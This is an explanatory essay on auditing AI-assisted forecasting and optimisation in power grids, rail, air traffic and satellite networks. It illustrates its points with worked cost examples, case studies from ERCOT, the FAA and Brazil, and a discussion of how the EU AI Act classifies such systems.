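# Auditing AI-assisted planning in critical infrastructure: separate checks for forecasts and optimisers

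## How AI-assisted planning works and what an audit of it means

AI-assisted planning in critical infrastructure means using two linked programs to plan how to run a power grid, a railway, an airspace or a satellite network. A forecaster predicts quantities such as tomorrow evening's electricity demand. Engineers usually build it by fitting a model to past data. An optimiser takes the forecast and searches for the cheapest or best plan that stays within fixed limits. People approve, change or reject the plan, and the approved version goes out as instructions to power stations, train crews, airlines or antennas. In an audit, an outsider examines what the programs and the people did on a given occasion and whether they did it properly.

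### One planning cycle, in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load and roughly 1,250 generating units, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025), its review of where it uses or could use such tools. Some units take many hours to start, so ERCOT has to decide early which ones must be running later. It calls this decision reliability unit commitment and revisits it as the hour gets closer. ERCOT's operating manual (2021) described a weekly study that an operator starts at 02:00 every day. It covers the next eight days and produces no orders. The day-ahead and hourly studies that follow can produce orders for a unit to start.

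Each study starts from the operating plans that power companies file, which list the units they expect to have available. The studies treat a unit with no entry as unavailable. They also use forecasts of load, wind and sun. There are several wind and solar forecasts for the next 168 hours. Mago's *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT* lists one that actual output should exceed half the time, a more cautious one that it should exceed 80% of the time, and versions for icing and extreme weather. The active forecast feeds the commitment study. Staff can also overwrite a forecast, and Mago's *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* dates the ability to override the wind forecast by hand to 2015. The optimiser may therefore receive a model's output or a version that somebody has corrected, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. The forecast may also be out of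 date. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 1192* (2025) warns operators that a wind forecast that has stopped updating could skew the hourly results.

Once the optimiser has run, an operator at the commitment desk has until 50 minutes past the hour to approve the result. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2035* (2026), in force since 1 September 2026, sets out the steps. The operator first checks the load forecasts and, if all of them seem unreasonable, picks the most reasonable one and calls the forecasting group. The operator then reviews any constraints that the plan violates, with an engineer available to judge whether a violation is real. Next, the operator goes through the recommended units and removes any that can start quickly enough for a later study to decide again, unless a reliability reason forces the decision now. The operator must give a reason for each such change, for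 example "Short start" or "Energy Uncertainty", and a message window appears if the reason is missing. If the results are unacceptable as a whole, the operator can reject them with a Disapprove button.

Once the operator gives approval, the system sends out the orders. ERCOT then has the operator compare two displays. If they don't match, start orders went out for units the operator thought they had removed, and someone has to cancel those orders one at a time. An auditor needs a record of both what a person approved and what the system executed, because the two can differ.

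### Plans, objectives and constraints

A plan is a list of choices, such as which power stations run at six in the evening and how much each produces. The objective is the quantity the planner wants to minimise, usually cost but sometimes delay or lost data. A constraint is a limit the plan must satisfy, such as the capacity of a line or the minimum distance between trains.

In a hypothetical grid with two stations, station A can produce up to 600 megawatts (MW) at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour. Station B can produce up to 500 MW at 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, and it costs 3,000 dollars to start. If the forecaster predicts 550 MW of demand for the coming hour, the cheapest plan is to run A alone, for 11,000 dollars. If it predicts 650 MW, the cheapest plan is to run A at full power and start B for the last 50 MW, for a total of 17,500 dollars. The cost rises by more than half when the forecast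 rises by less than a fifth, because demand above 600 MW requires starting a second station. A rise from 450 to 550 MW would only have increased A's output.

Write *x* for the plan and *f* for the forecast. The optimiser's task is then:

**choose *x* to minimise cost(*x*, *f*), subject to the constraints.**

In the two-station grid, *x* consists of A's output, B's output and the choice of whether to start B. The constraints are that A's output is at most 600, B's is at most 500 (and zero if B is off), and the two add up to *f*. The forecast appears in a constraint here, but in other problems it appears in the cost, for instance when the forecaster predicts prices.

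Real programs often heavily penalise breaking certain limits instead of forbidding it, so that they still return a plan when none satisfies every limit. This is one way a finished plan can break limits, and one reason a control room has to check for violations.

### Trains, flights and satellite beams

On a railway, the forecast covers where each train will be and how late it will run. The plan *x* is the order and timing of trains through each stretch of track, and the cost is typically passenger delay. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), a position paper for a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, describes the problem of rescheduling trains after a breakdown. No known method guarantees the best answer quickly on a large network, and Swiss Federal Railways alone has more than 12,000 switches. Staff have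 various tools to help them, but they still do the work mainly by hand.

When flights exceed capacity in European air traffic, the most common remedy is a regulation, which delays flights on the ground. The forecast is how many aircraft would enter a piece of airspace if none were delayed, the plan is which of them wait and for how long, and the constraint is how many aircraft the controllers there can handle. *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System* (Belkoura, 2021) describes an attempt at EUROCONTROL's control centre in Maastricht to improve the counts of aircraft per sector by better predicting flight paths, up to six hours before an aircraft enters the centre's airspace. Staff can use the tool that receives those counts to try out options such as splitting a busy sector in two, so people do part of the search for a plan.

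The United States began using a tool of this kind in September 2026. A one-page fact sheet from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes software that predicts traffic flows and conflicts from airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, then updates its planning recommendations through the day. The software uses about 200 data streams, according to Ryan (2026), *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*. A companion system, FMDS, estimates traffic flows and capacity limits for managers at the agency's Command Center, who the FAA says will adjust flight schedules and trajectories. The fact sheet gives the goal as zero delays at the start of the day, but it doesn't include an objective in the sense above, so readers cannot tell how the software weighs a ten-minute delay for one airline against the same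 delay for another.

Satellites in low orbit have a different shortage, since they have few beams and many areas to serve. With beam hopping, a satellite points a beam at one area (a cell) for a few milliseconds, then at the next. The forecast is how much data the users in each cell will want, and the plan is how many time slots each cell gets. Demirci, Mantelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forecasting Accuracy Enough?*, simulated three cells that share one beam in slots of one millisecond. Their planner divides the slots in proportion to each cell's forecast demand plus the data already waiting for it. Since the exact shares are rarely whole numbers, it rounds them down and gives the leftover slots to the cells with the largest fractional parts. This produces the whole-number split closest to the exact shares, so the rule solves a small problem of the general form, in which the quantity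 minimised is the distance from those shares.

Suppose there are 15 slots and the weights are 7, 3 and 2. The exact shares are 8.75, 3.75 and 2.5, and the cells receive 9, 4 and 2 slots. If a new forecast raises the third cell's weight from 2 to 4, the split becomes 8, 3 and 4. The second cell loses a slot even though its own forecast has not changed, and the explanation is in the third cell's data.

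How much the forecast matters depends on how tight the constraint is. With the beam 95% busy, Demirci and colleagues' simulation dropped 2.68 bits per million with the more accurate of two forecasters and 4.30 with the less accurate one, a gap well within the variation between runs. At 90%, it dropped none with either forecaster. The simulation leaves out radio conditions and the satellite's motion, which a real planner also has to handle. Some researchers build uncertainty into the constraints, as in *Chance-Constrained Joint Beam Hopping Scheduling and Bandwidth Allocation for LEO Satellites* (2026). A chance constraint is a limit that must hold with a stated probability, such as 95%, instead of always.

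### Interpretability, explanation and auditability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a component gets from its inputs to its output. A decision tree is highly interpretable because a reader can follow its if-then questions to the answer. ERCOT's forecast of the charge held by batteries on its grid is much less interpretable because it averages the results of seven kinds of model. For power grids, Mussi and colleagues want people to be able to understand the mechanism and modify it when the system behaves unexpectedly. Where no model that allows this is adequate for the task, they accept explanation instead.

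An after-the-fact explanation uses a separate method to account for a model's output. Two common methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one prediction. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have altered the result. In the two-station grid, for example, station B would have stayed off if the forecast had been 600 MW or lower. These explanations are useful, but LIME's formula is a second model, and it can mislead a reader who applies it far from the case it was fitted to. ERCOT lists interpretability among the aims of explanation methods, which blurs the distinction between a model that people can understand directly and one that is explained by a separate method.

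A planning system is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct and test what it did from records kept at the time. This depends less on the model than on whether the operator stored the inputs, the program versions, the forecast given to the optimiser, the plan it returned, and any changes people made.

Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. Informer, one of the forecasters that Demirci and colleagues tested, is opaque because it is a neural network with about 11.3 million adjustable numbers, and no one can tell from them why it made a particular forecast. It is still auditable if the operator keeps those numbers together with the inputs, the software version and the output, because an outsider can then run the forecast again, confirm the result and try the same network on other days.

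A decision can be impossible to audit even when the forecast formula behind it is easy to interpret. For example, a forecast might be last week's demand at the same hour plus 2%, which any clerk could compute. If nobody recorded which demand value went in, whether the margin was 2% or 3% that day, or whether someone overrode the result, nobody can establish what the optimiser received.

Explanations can also become separated from the records needed to check them. A SHAP chart in an old email may show that temperature raised a forecast, but an auditor can't check the chart without the model and its inputs. Similarly, when an operator in the Texas control room types "Energy Uncertainty" as a reason, the entry records the operator's motive, but an auditor needs the stored forecast to judge whether the motive was a good one.

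### Who asks for an audit

The operator wants to know which part to fix. ERCOT's staff found that most pricing anomalies in the real-time market came from wrong input data in the program that dispatches power stations, and that some of the errors could go undetected for over six months. In such a case, the optimiser may have worked correctly on the wrong data. An operator that deletes its input records after 90 days could not check this for errors discovered later.

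A market participant has a narrower question, with money at stake: why did the grid operator order this power station to run instead of a competitor's, and did it apply the same rule to both? Such orders are important enough in Texas that the market's independent monitor, Potomac Economics, gives them their own section in its *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025). Airlines have a similar question about delays. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict the Evolution of Air Traffic Flow*, Dalmau, Genestier and colleagues (2021) note that a flight's ground delay can change between when a regulation first applies to it and when it departs, which they attribute to how the slot-allocation system works. An airline that wants to know why its delay grew therefore needs the slot-allocation records, because evidence that the traffic forecast was accurate would not explain the change.

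Regulators and legislators ask whether the operator tested the system well enough to rely on it, and whether the human check is real. SMART shows how quickly these questions can become contentious. The FAA started with the airspace around Washington and in November 2026 extended the tool to all 22 of its air route traffic control centres. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that the agency says its specialists validate the recommendations and controllers keep the final say, while the controllers' union complains that nobody consulted it on design, testing or implementation. Twenty-five lawmakers asked for a pause. House Democrats went to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Outside review has a particular role here because the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation. The Washington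 pilot reportedly rerouted 180 flights, saving about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. These savings are relative to flights that never took place, so to check them an auditor would need the original route, the forecast at the time and the recommendation for each of the 180.

An accident investigator starts from a single event and asks whether it would have happened anyway. On 13 November 2026, within days of the SMART expansion, a nationwide ground stop halted departures. Thakker (2026) reports in *FAA SMART AI Nationwide* that the software's developer, Air Space Intelligence, denied that SMART was the cause. The denial may well be right, but an investigator could settle the question only with records of what the tool recommended in the hours before the stop, who acted on the recommendations, and what the traffic plan would have been without them.

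## Why forecasts and optimisers need different checks

An investigator with complete records of the forecast, the constraints and the plan can check some things without knowing what happened afterwards, such as whether the plan required more power from a station than it can produce, or whether supply added up to the forecast demand. These checks are simple arithmetic, and somebody could have done them before the plan took effect. But nobody could judge the forecast until the hour it covered had passed, and even then a single hour is weak evidence of whether it was good.

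### What an auditor can know, and when

In the two-station grid described earlier, station A can produce up to 600 MW. For a forecast of 650 MW, a plan that runs A at 600 MW and B at 50 MW passes every check. A plan that runs A at 620 MW fails regardless of what happens later. Grid operators routinely make such checks. *Operations Planning*, a mandatory reliability standard for the US bulk power system, requires each transmission operator to have an analysis that lets it assess whether the next day's planned operations will exceed its limits.

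An auditor can also find out in advance whether a much cheaper plan was available for the same forecast. If there are only two or three choices, the auditor can cost them all. On a large problem, the solver (the program that searches for a plan) tracks the lowest cost it has not yet ruled out. The optimality gap is the difference between that figure and the cost of the plan it found. If the gap is 1% of the plan's cost, no permitted plan can be more than 1% cheaper. These checks show that the plan can serve 650 MW, but they take the forecast as given, so they are no evidence that demand will be 650 MW.

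*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes a similar distinction for computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry. People can prove the mathematical parts of such a model correct because those parts form a closed system, in which the modeller defines what the symbols mean. The model as a whole is never closed, because its inputs are incompletely known and its measurements rest on further assumptions. Agreement with observations therefore makes the model more probable but can't prove it true. The same applies to forecasts of electricity demand or air traffic, which have the added difficulty that people change their habits.

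An auditor checks a forecast by comparing it with what happened, but one comparison is rarely enough. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that demand will exceed 1,000 MW and demand reaches 1,040 MW, the forecaster may still be right, since demand should exceed 1,000 MW on one in ten such evenings. The auditor needs many evenings to see whether the stated chances match the observed frequencies, which is called calibration. Rare events provide few cases to count. *Forecast verification*, a reference site maintained by meteorologists, also warns that pooling many cases can hide differences between conditions and bias the result towards the most common ones. For example, a demand forecaster with an excellent annual score may be poor on the five hottest evenings of the year.

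Sometimes the predicted outcome can't be observed. Once European air traffic staff hold some flights on the ground, for example, nobody can see how many aircraft would have entered the airspace without the delays. If the forecast was 60 aircraft and the count is 45, the forecast may have been inaccurate, or the delays may have reduced traffic as intended.

| | Forecast | Plan from the optimiser |
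|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | Agreement with events over many cases, including the rare ones that cost most | Every written constraint holds, and no permitted plan is cheaper by more than a known amount |
| When an auditor can know | After the event, and only statistically | Before use, for the forecast received |
| What causes silent failure | Conditions change, a good average hides bad rare cases, or luck hides a bias | A constraint is missing or out of date, or the forecast is wrong |
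| What evidence an auditor needs | A long run of forecasts as first issued, with times and versions, and the matching outcomes | The exact forecast, constraints, costs and solver result for the decision in question |

### One evening hour with three power plants

A grid operator has to plan one hour with three plants. Plant A produces up to 900 MW at €40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Plant B can add up to 300 MW at €60 per MWh, but it costs €5,000 to start and the operator must order it the day before. Plant C can add 100 MW at €200 per MWh and needs no notice. If the plants don't meet demand, some customers lose power, and the operator counts each unserved MWh as a cost of €10,000.

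The forecaster predicts 920 MW. With B off, A produces 900 MW and C the other 20 MW, for €40,000. With B on, the last 20 MW cost only €1,200, but the cost of starting B brings the total to €42,200. The optimiser leaves B off, which is the right answer for 920 MW.

Demand then turns out to be 1,050 MW, and it is too late to start B. Running A and C at full power costs €56,000, and the 50 MW that go unserved add €500,000.

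| | Demand is 920 MW | Demand is 1,050 MW |
|---|---|---|
| B off | €40,000 | €556,000 |
| B on | €42,200 | €50,000 |

This two-step structure is standard in power planning. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) describes real-time operation as a second optimisation that takes the previous day's on-off decisions as fixed. At that stage the operator can no longer choose B, but can pay to raise or lower the output of the running plants, or pay a penalty for cutting off demand.

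A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the best plan in hindsight. Leaving B off on the evening when demand is 1,050 MW has a regret of €506,000. The opposite error, starting B when demand is 920 MW, has a regret of €2,200. An auditor will not find the fault behind the €506,000 regret in the optimiser. If the auditor replays the decision by running it again from its records, the optimiser will leave B off every time, because that is the cheapest plan for the forecast it received.

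How likely must 1,050 MW be before B is worth starting? Assume for simplicity that demand will be either 1,050 MW, with probability *p*, or 920 MW. Starting B saves €506,000 in the first case and wastes €2,200 in the second. The two balance when

**506,000 × *p* = 2,200 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 2,200 / 508,200, or about 0.43%.**

That is one evening in 231. A forecaster that supplies only the 920 MW figure leaves out the fact the decision depends on.

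A forecaster with a lower average error can even lead to more expensive plans. Suppose demand is 920 MW on 99 of 100 such evenings and 1,050 MW on the other. A forecaster that always predicts 920 MW has an average error of 1.3 MW, while a cruder one that always predicts 960 MW has an average error of 40.5 MW. But any forecast above about 936 MW makes B worth starting, so with the cruder forecaster the optimiser starts B every evening. The average cost is then €42,278 per evening, against €45,160 with the more accurate forecaster. The cruder forecaster does better only because it happens to err mostly on the high side, and if the high evening came once in a thousand, its plans would cost more. An optimiser given the probability of high demand as well as the best guess could do well in both cases.

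A threshold of 0.43% is also hard to test. If the true chance of a high evening is 0.43% and evenings are independent, a year of records contains 1.6 high evenings on average, and about one year in five contains none. An auditor with one year of data can hardly distinguish a chance of 0.2% from one of 0.8%, although B should stay off in the first case and run in the second.

### When errors in one direction cost more

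Meteorologists have a general rule for decisions like the one about plant B. A precaution that costs *C* is worth taking against a possible loss *L* once the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*). If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%. For plant B, *C* is €2,200 and *L* is €508,200.

Often the planner has to choose an amount instead of a yes or no, such as how much generation to have ready. The rule then picks out a quantile, which is the level that demand stays below with a given probability. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, give the formula

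***q* = *C*(under) / (*C*(under) + *C*(over)),**

where the two costs are those of forecasting one megawatt-hour too low and one too high. If forecasting too low costs nine times as much, *q* is 0.9, and the operator should plan for the level that demand stays below nine times in ten. A forecast of the average is the wrong number to pass to the optimiser in that case, however accurate it is.

For a solar plant that has to commit to an output a day ahead, a low forecast is more cautious than a high one. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) tested several models with a penalty three times as heavy for forecasting too much output as for forecasting too little. One model had a lower penalty than another despite a larger root-mean-square error, a common accuracy measure that ignores the direction of an error. The test calculated the penalty for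 each hour separately and left out storage, so it doesn't give the full cost to a plant with a battery.

Hong and Lee found that forecasts with similar average errors can require different amounts of spare capacity. They trained neural networks on two years of hourly demand data from California. Two versions of one model had average errors of 3.69% and 3.84%. To cover demand in 99.5% of cases, the first version would have needed spare capacity of 14.17% on top of its forecast, and the second 17.45%. On a forecast of 30,000 MW, the difference is almost 1,000 MW, the size of a large power station. The first version's forecasts were also 355 MW too high on average, while the second's were 326 MW too low. The average error did not show this because it measures the size of errors and not their direction.

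An auditor needs to check a forecaster's bias as well as its reserve requirement, because a forecaster can achieve small reserves by consistently predicting too much. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety". When they retrained another model to give more weight to extreme values, its reserve requirement fell from 28.70% to 13.83%, but its average overestimate rose from 109 MW to 1,862 MW. The operator would still be paying for the same protection, through overestimates instead of reserves. A version with a penalty on overestimates reduced the average overestimate to 456 MW, with a reserve requirement of 15.18%.

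Somebody also has to choose the cost ratio. Hong and Lee tried to derive it from California's market prices and found that yearly average prices could imply planning for less than the median demand, and so falling short more than half the time. Market prices leave out much of the harm a blackout does, so Hong and Lee multiply the market ratio by an explicit premium for reliability. An auditor can then see the premium and ask who approved it.

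The distinction behind these separate checks is an old one in weather forecasting. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated a forecast's quality, or how well it matches observations, from its value, or how much it benefits people who act on it. The relation between the two is nonlinear, and Murphy noted that it may not always run in the same direction, so a forecast can improve on some measure of quality and lead to worse decisions.

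### The optimiser's curse

Optimisation can also concentrate errors in the plan it selects, because the option that looks best is often the one whose value was most overestimated. Suppose an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages about 0.85. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects about 0.85 on average and gets zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

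The effect shrinks when one option really is better than the rest, because that option is then chosen on merit more often. In the correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and at 0.21 when they lie two apart. These figures replace 0.22 and 0.05, which resulted from a mistake in their simulation. The effect grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good ones, the expected overestimate is about two standard deviations, and an optimiser for a power grid may compare far more than 30 plans.

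When the aim is to minimise cost, the curse makes the chosen plan look cheaper than it is. If three plans would each actually cost €40,000 and the estimates are typically off by €1,000, the lowest estimate averages about €39,150. The same thing happens when a program picks the plan that would have cost least on past data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows that the plan's average cost on those data is a biased estimate of its future cost, and relates this bias to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the data it learned from.

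The strength of the optimiser's curse depends on whether the options share their errors. If one wrong demand forecast raises the estimated cost of every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the error doesn't affect which plan the optimiser picks. The danger is greater when each option depends on a separate estimate, as when choosing among wind farms that each have their own forecast.

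The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the spread of all the estimates to decide how far to trust each one. If true costs vary between plans about as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway to the average, so a plan that looks €2,000 cheaper than average should count as €1,000 cheaper. This corrects the expected saving, but it can change the choice of plan only if some estimates are noisier than others.

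The cost estimates for the selected plans can be biased even when neither program is at fault. The estimates may be unbiased across all the options, and the optimiser may have correctly found the lowest one. Because the bias appears only among the plans it selected, an auditor has to compare the estimated costs of those plans with their actual costs.

### Optimisers also rest on fallible data

An optimiser is arguably no more reliable than a forecaster, because its constraints and costs are also someone's description of the world. Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia (2026), in *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts*, point out that Brazil's official power-planning software, which calculates the value of stored water, still doesn't explicitly represent the limits of the transmission network. A plan can therefore satisfy every constraint in the software and still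 overload a line that the software leaves out. Earlier research cited in the paper found that such simplifications can produce plans that perform poorly under realistic conditions.

The costs are also open to dispute. The three-plant example assumed a cost of €10,000 for each unserved megawatt-hour. At €1,000, the threshold for starting plant B would rise from 0.43% to 3.8%. No test of the solver can show which value is right, because the choice depends on a judgement about how bad it is for people to lose power.

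The sceptic is right about this, so the distinction needs to be more precise. An auditor can prove in advance only that a plan satisfies the constraints as written. That a line can carry 600 MW is a claim about the world, and the argument of Oreskes and colleagues applies to it as it does to any forecast. The practical difference is that the line already exists, so an engineer can inspect it before the plan takes effect, which is impossible for tomorrow's demand. This difference disappears when the limit itself depends on the future. For example, an overhead line can carry more current when wind cools it. An operator who sets the line's capacity from a weather prediction is therefore using a second forecast, and the auditor should test it as one.

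### Judging the system as a whole

A more radical objection is that the parts don't matter, because customers care whether the lights stay on and what they pay, and checking the forecast or the optimiser alone measures neither. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues for "system-wise judgment", in which people evaluate a decision by its contribution to the whole system after human responses, delays, constraints and feedback take effect. It warns that decisions that look sensible locally can become unreliable at system level. The proposal is conceptual, so it offers mainly an argument rather than measurements.

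The argument has much in its favour. In the example of 100 evenings, the forecaster with the much larger average error led to the cheaper plans. In the satellite simulation by Demirci and colleagues, ranking the forecasters by accuracy would have shown a difference that did not affect users while the beam had spare capacity. Testing the two programs separately also cannot reveal the optimiser's curse. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker’s Perspective* (2025) compares weather models by the decisions they lead to in farming, civil protection and renewable energy, and examines how far good calibration leads to good decisions. Some engineers go further and train the forecaster to lower the cost of the resulting decisions, an approach called decision-focused learning.

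A bad forecast can still lead to a good year, so an auditor who only adds up the costs and failures of a year's plans and compares the totals with a benchmark could miss it. Brazil is again the best-documented case.

Hydropower supplied 57.7% of Brazil's electricity in 2025. Water that a dam releases today is not available in the dry season, so the planning software gives stored water a value that depends on the forecast of river inflow. If that forecast is too high, the software undervalues the water, plans to use more of it now, and delays running the gas, oil and coal plants that could have saved it. The official forecasts return towards the long-term average of a record that begins in 1931, but severe droughts over the last decade kept inflows below that average for long periods. Brigatto and colleagues proved for a simplified system with one reservoir that a planner with an optimistic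 forecast releases at least as much water for power now as one with an accurate forecast.

They then used detailed data from the real system to simulate five years of operation under two policies that differed only in their inflow forecasts. One used the official method and the other a corrected version. Over 2,000 rainfall scenarios, the official forecasts led to average costs about seven times as high, and to power cuts in 10.3% of scenarios against 0.9%. The factor of seven is not an estimate of what Brazil actually paid. The simulation favours the corrected policy, because the same corrected model shaped that policy and generated the scenarios. The real operator also departed from the official plan and ordered extra thermal generation when reservoirs ran low. Those emergency orders cost more than 3.8 billion dollars in the 2021 crisis.

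Rain in 2022 and 2023 helped the reservoirs recover, and actual operation moved back into line with the plans, although the forecasting method had not been corrected. An auditor who judged the system by its results in those two years would have approved it. As Brigatto and colleagues write, wet years can "validate empirically a forecast that is systematically optimistic". Oreskes and colleagues had described the general problem in 1994, that two errors can cancel out, often without anyone being able to tell. Good results can also hide a mistake in the three-plant example. If the chance of high demand is 1%, leaving plant B off is the wrong policy, yet it saves €2,200 on 99 evenings out of 100.

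Results for the whole system are also a poor guide to what needs fixing. Brazil's plans sometimes overestimated the energy stored in reservoirs six months ahead by about a third of the country's total storage capacity. The inflow forecasts could explain that, but so could the missing network limits or the operator's own decisions. To narrow down the cause, Brigatto and colleagues had to measure the forecast errors separately. These errors had a correlation with the errors in planned storage of 0.83 over three months and 0.76 over twelve. They note that the historical record alone cannot establish the cause.

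Auditors still need the overall results, because without them they would miss the optimiser's curse and could not tell whether extra accuracy was worth paying for. Brigatto and colleagues want regulators to judge official inflow models by statistical tests and by how well planned operation matches what then happens, with independent validation. But the forecast test found a statistically significant optimistic bias in both of the regions they examined, even with two wet years included in the official data from January 2011 to October 2026.

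## Deciding which laws and official guidance apply

Whether an operator has to run tests like these, or keep the records they need, depends on where it works and what its software does. The broadest law in this area is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A power company's planning program is normally high-risk only if it counts as an AI system, the Act lists the company's sector, a government has designated the company as critical, and the program is a safety component.

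### Is each program an "AI system"?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this wording, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The European Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted the guidelines on 29 July.

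A demand forecaster fitted to past data seems clearly to qualify as an AI system. It learns from past weather and demand by supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples paired with the right answers, and the Commission lists this among the techniques that make something an AI system. The forecaster still qualifies if it stops learning once it is in use, because under the definition a system "may" adapt but does not have to. It also qualifies if a person approves every plan, because the Commission counts a program as partly independent when it produces an output that nobody specified by hand. A program that forecasts demand as last week's plus 2% would probably not qualify, because the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

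It is harder to tell whether the optimiser counts as an AI system. The European Commission names "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that work from encoded knowledge instead of data, but it also excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate traditional optimisation methods. Read literally, the exclusion covers programs that help an optimiser and leaves open whether an ordinary optimiser is an AI system. One could argue that it is, because it searches, or that it isn't, because it only executes rules people wrote.

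A learned solver, which is a model trained to imitate an optimiser's answers at much higher speed, fits the exclusion better than the optimiser itself. This is odd from an auditor's point of view, because an ordinary solver can report an optimality gap, which bounds how much cheaper another plan might be, while a learned solver gives no such bound.

The guidelines also include a satellite example. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), machine learning that predicts network traffic so that a satellite system can allocate its resources better may fall outside the definition. This closely matches the beam-hopping system that Demirci and colleagues simulated, including its neural-network forecaster. Such an exclusion would be hard to explain, because the Commission's own account of supervised learning seems to cover a network trained on past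 traffic. Data Protection Report adds a caveat for systems that combine optimisation with other techniques, as most planning systems do.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to the same passage. The Commission had excluded logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to data that estimates the chance of an event, but ICCL argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the definition covers it. ICCL seems right, because logistic regression learns from data and produces predictions. An operator would therefore take a risk by relying on this exclusion for a forecaster. For the optimiser, it would be sensible to record which reading the operator adopted and why, so that an auditor can at least see the reasoning.

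### Listed sectors and critical entities

Under the Act's Annex III, software is high-risk if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The annex does not list railways, air traffic or space, but software in those sectors can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party approval under certain EU product laws, including those on rail systems, civil aviation and radio equipment. For trains and aircraft, the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to each sector's own rules and standards. A satellite company that sells a public communications service may count as digital infrastructure.

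The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May 2026, add a further condition. Infrastructure software is high-risk under Annex III only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as critical under a separate directive on the resilience of critical entities. Two neighbouring grid companies could therefore run the same software and have different duties. A company doesn't have to tell its supplier that it has been designated as critical, so the supplier may not know which customers the rules cover. The Commission suggests that critical operators can demand compliance in their contracts without giving the reason. An auditor should ask the operator whether it has been designated, because the software's documentation won't show this.

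These guidelines will not be binding, even when final. In July 2026 the Commission still called them a draft on its help site for the Act, so anyone relying on the examples below should first check for a final text.

### What makes something a safety component

The Act defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A forecaster could meet only the second condition. The European Commission concentrates on the first in its draft, asking whether the program itself directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against events that would injure people or damage property. It excludes systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", which describes most forecasters and optimisers.

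The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats the examples from the draft. These are the ones closest to planning:

| What the system does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes | No | No direct link between the system and potential harm |
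| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
| Detects anomalies in grid data so that an operator can check them | No | It only adds to what the operator knows |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability | Yes | None given |
| Predicts sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
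| Analyses traffic to improve its flow, without directly changing signals | No | Traffic systems can function without it |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |

The two traffic examples fit the Commission's test well, because one program changes the lights and the other only informs people. But the sewage program, like the second traffic program, doesn't act on anything. It makes a prediction, and a person or another program has to close a valve or warn the waterworks. The demand forecaster also only predicts, and somebody else starts the power station.

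The Commission doesn't consistently classify programs by whether they predict a danger. That would be a reasonable way to distinguish the sewage program, which predicts a danger, from the demand forecaster, which predicts an ordinary quantity. But a coming outage is also a danger, and the outage predictor is outside the high-risk class.

The anomaly detectors are even harder to tell apart. Both look for unusual patterns in data from a working grid and pass the results to people. Only part of the excluded example fits a possible distinction between supporting decisions on critical functions, which would be high-risk, and helping engineers improve the grid later. In that part, the output is "the basis for future improvements". The rest of the example describes anomalies that an operator checks during operation. The Commission excludes the example because it exists to "enrich the decision-making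 process", but a system that supports decisions about grid stability does that too.

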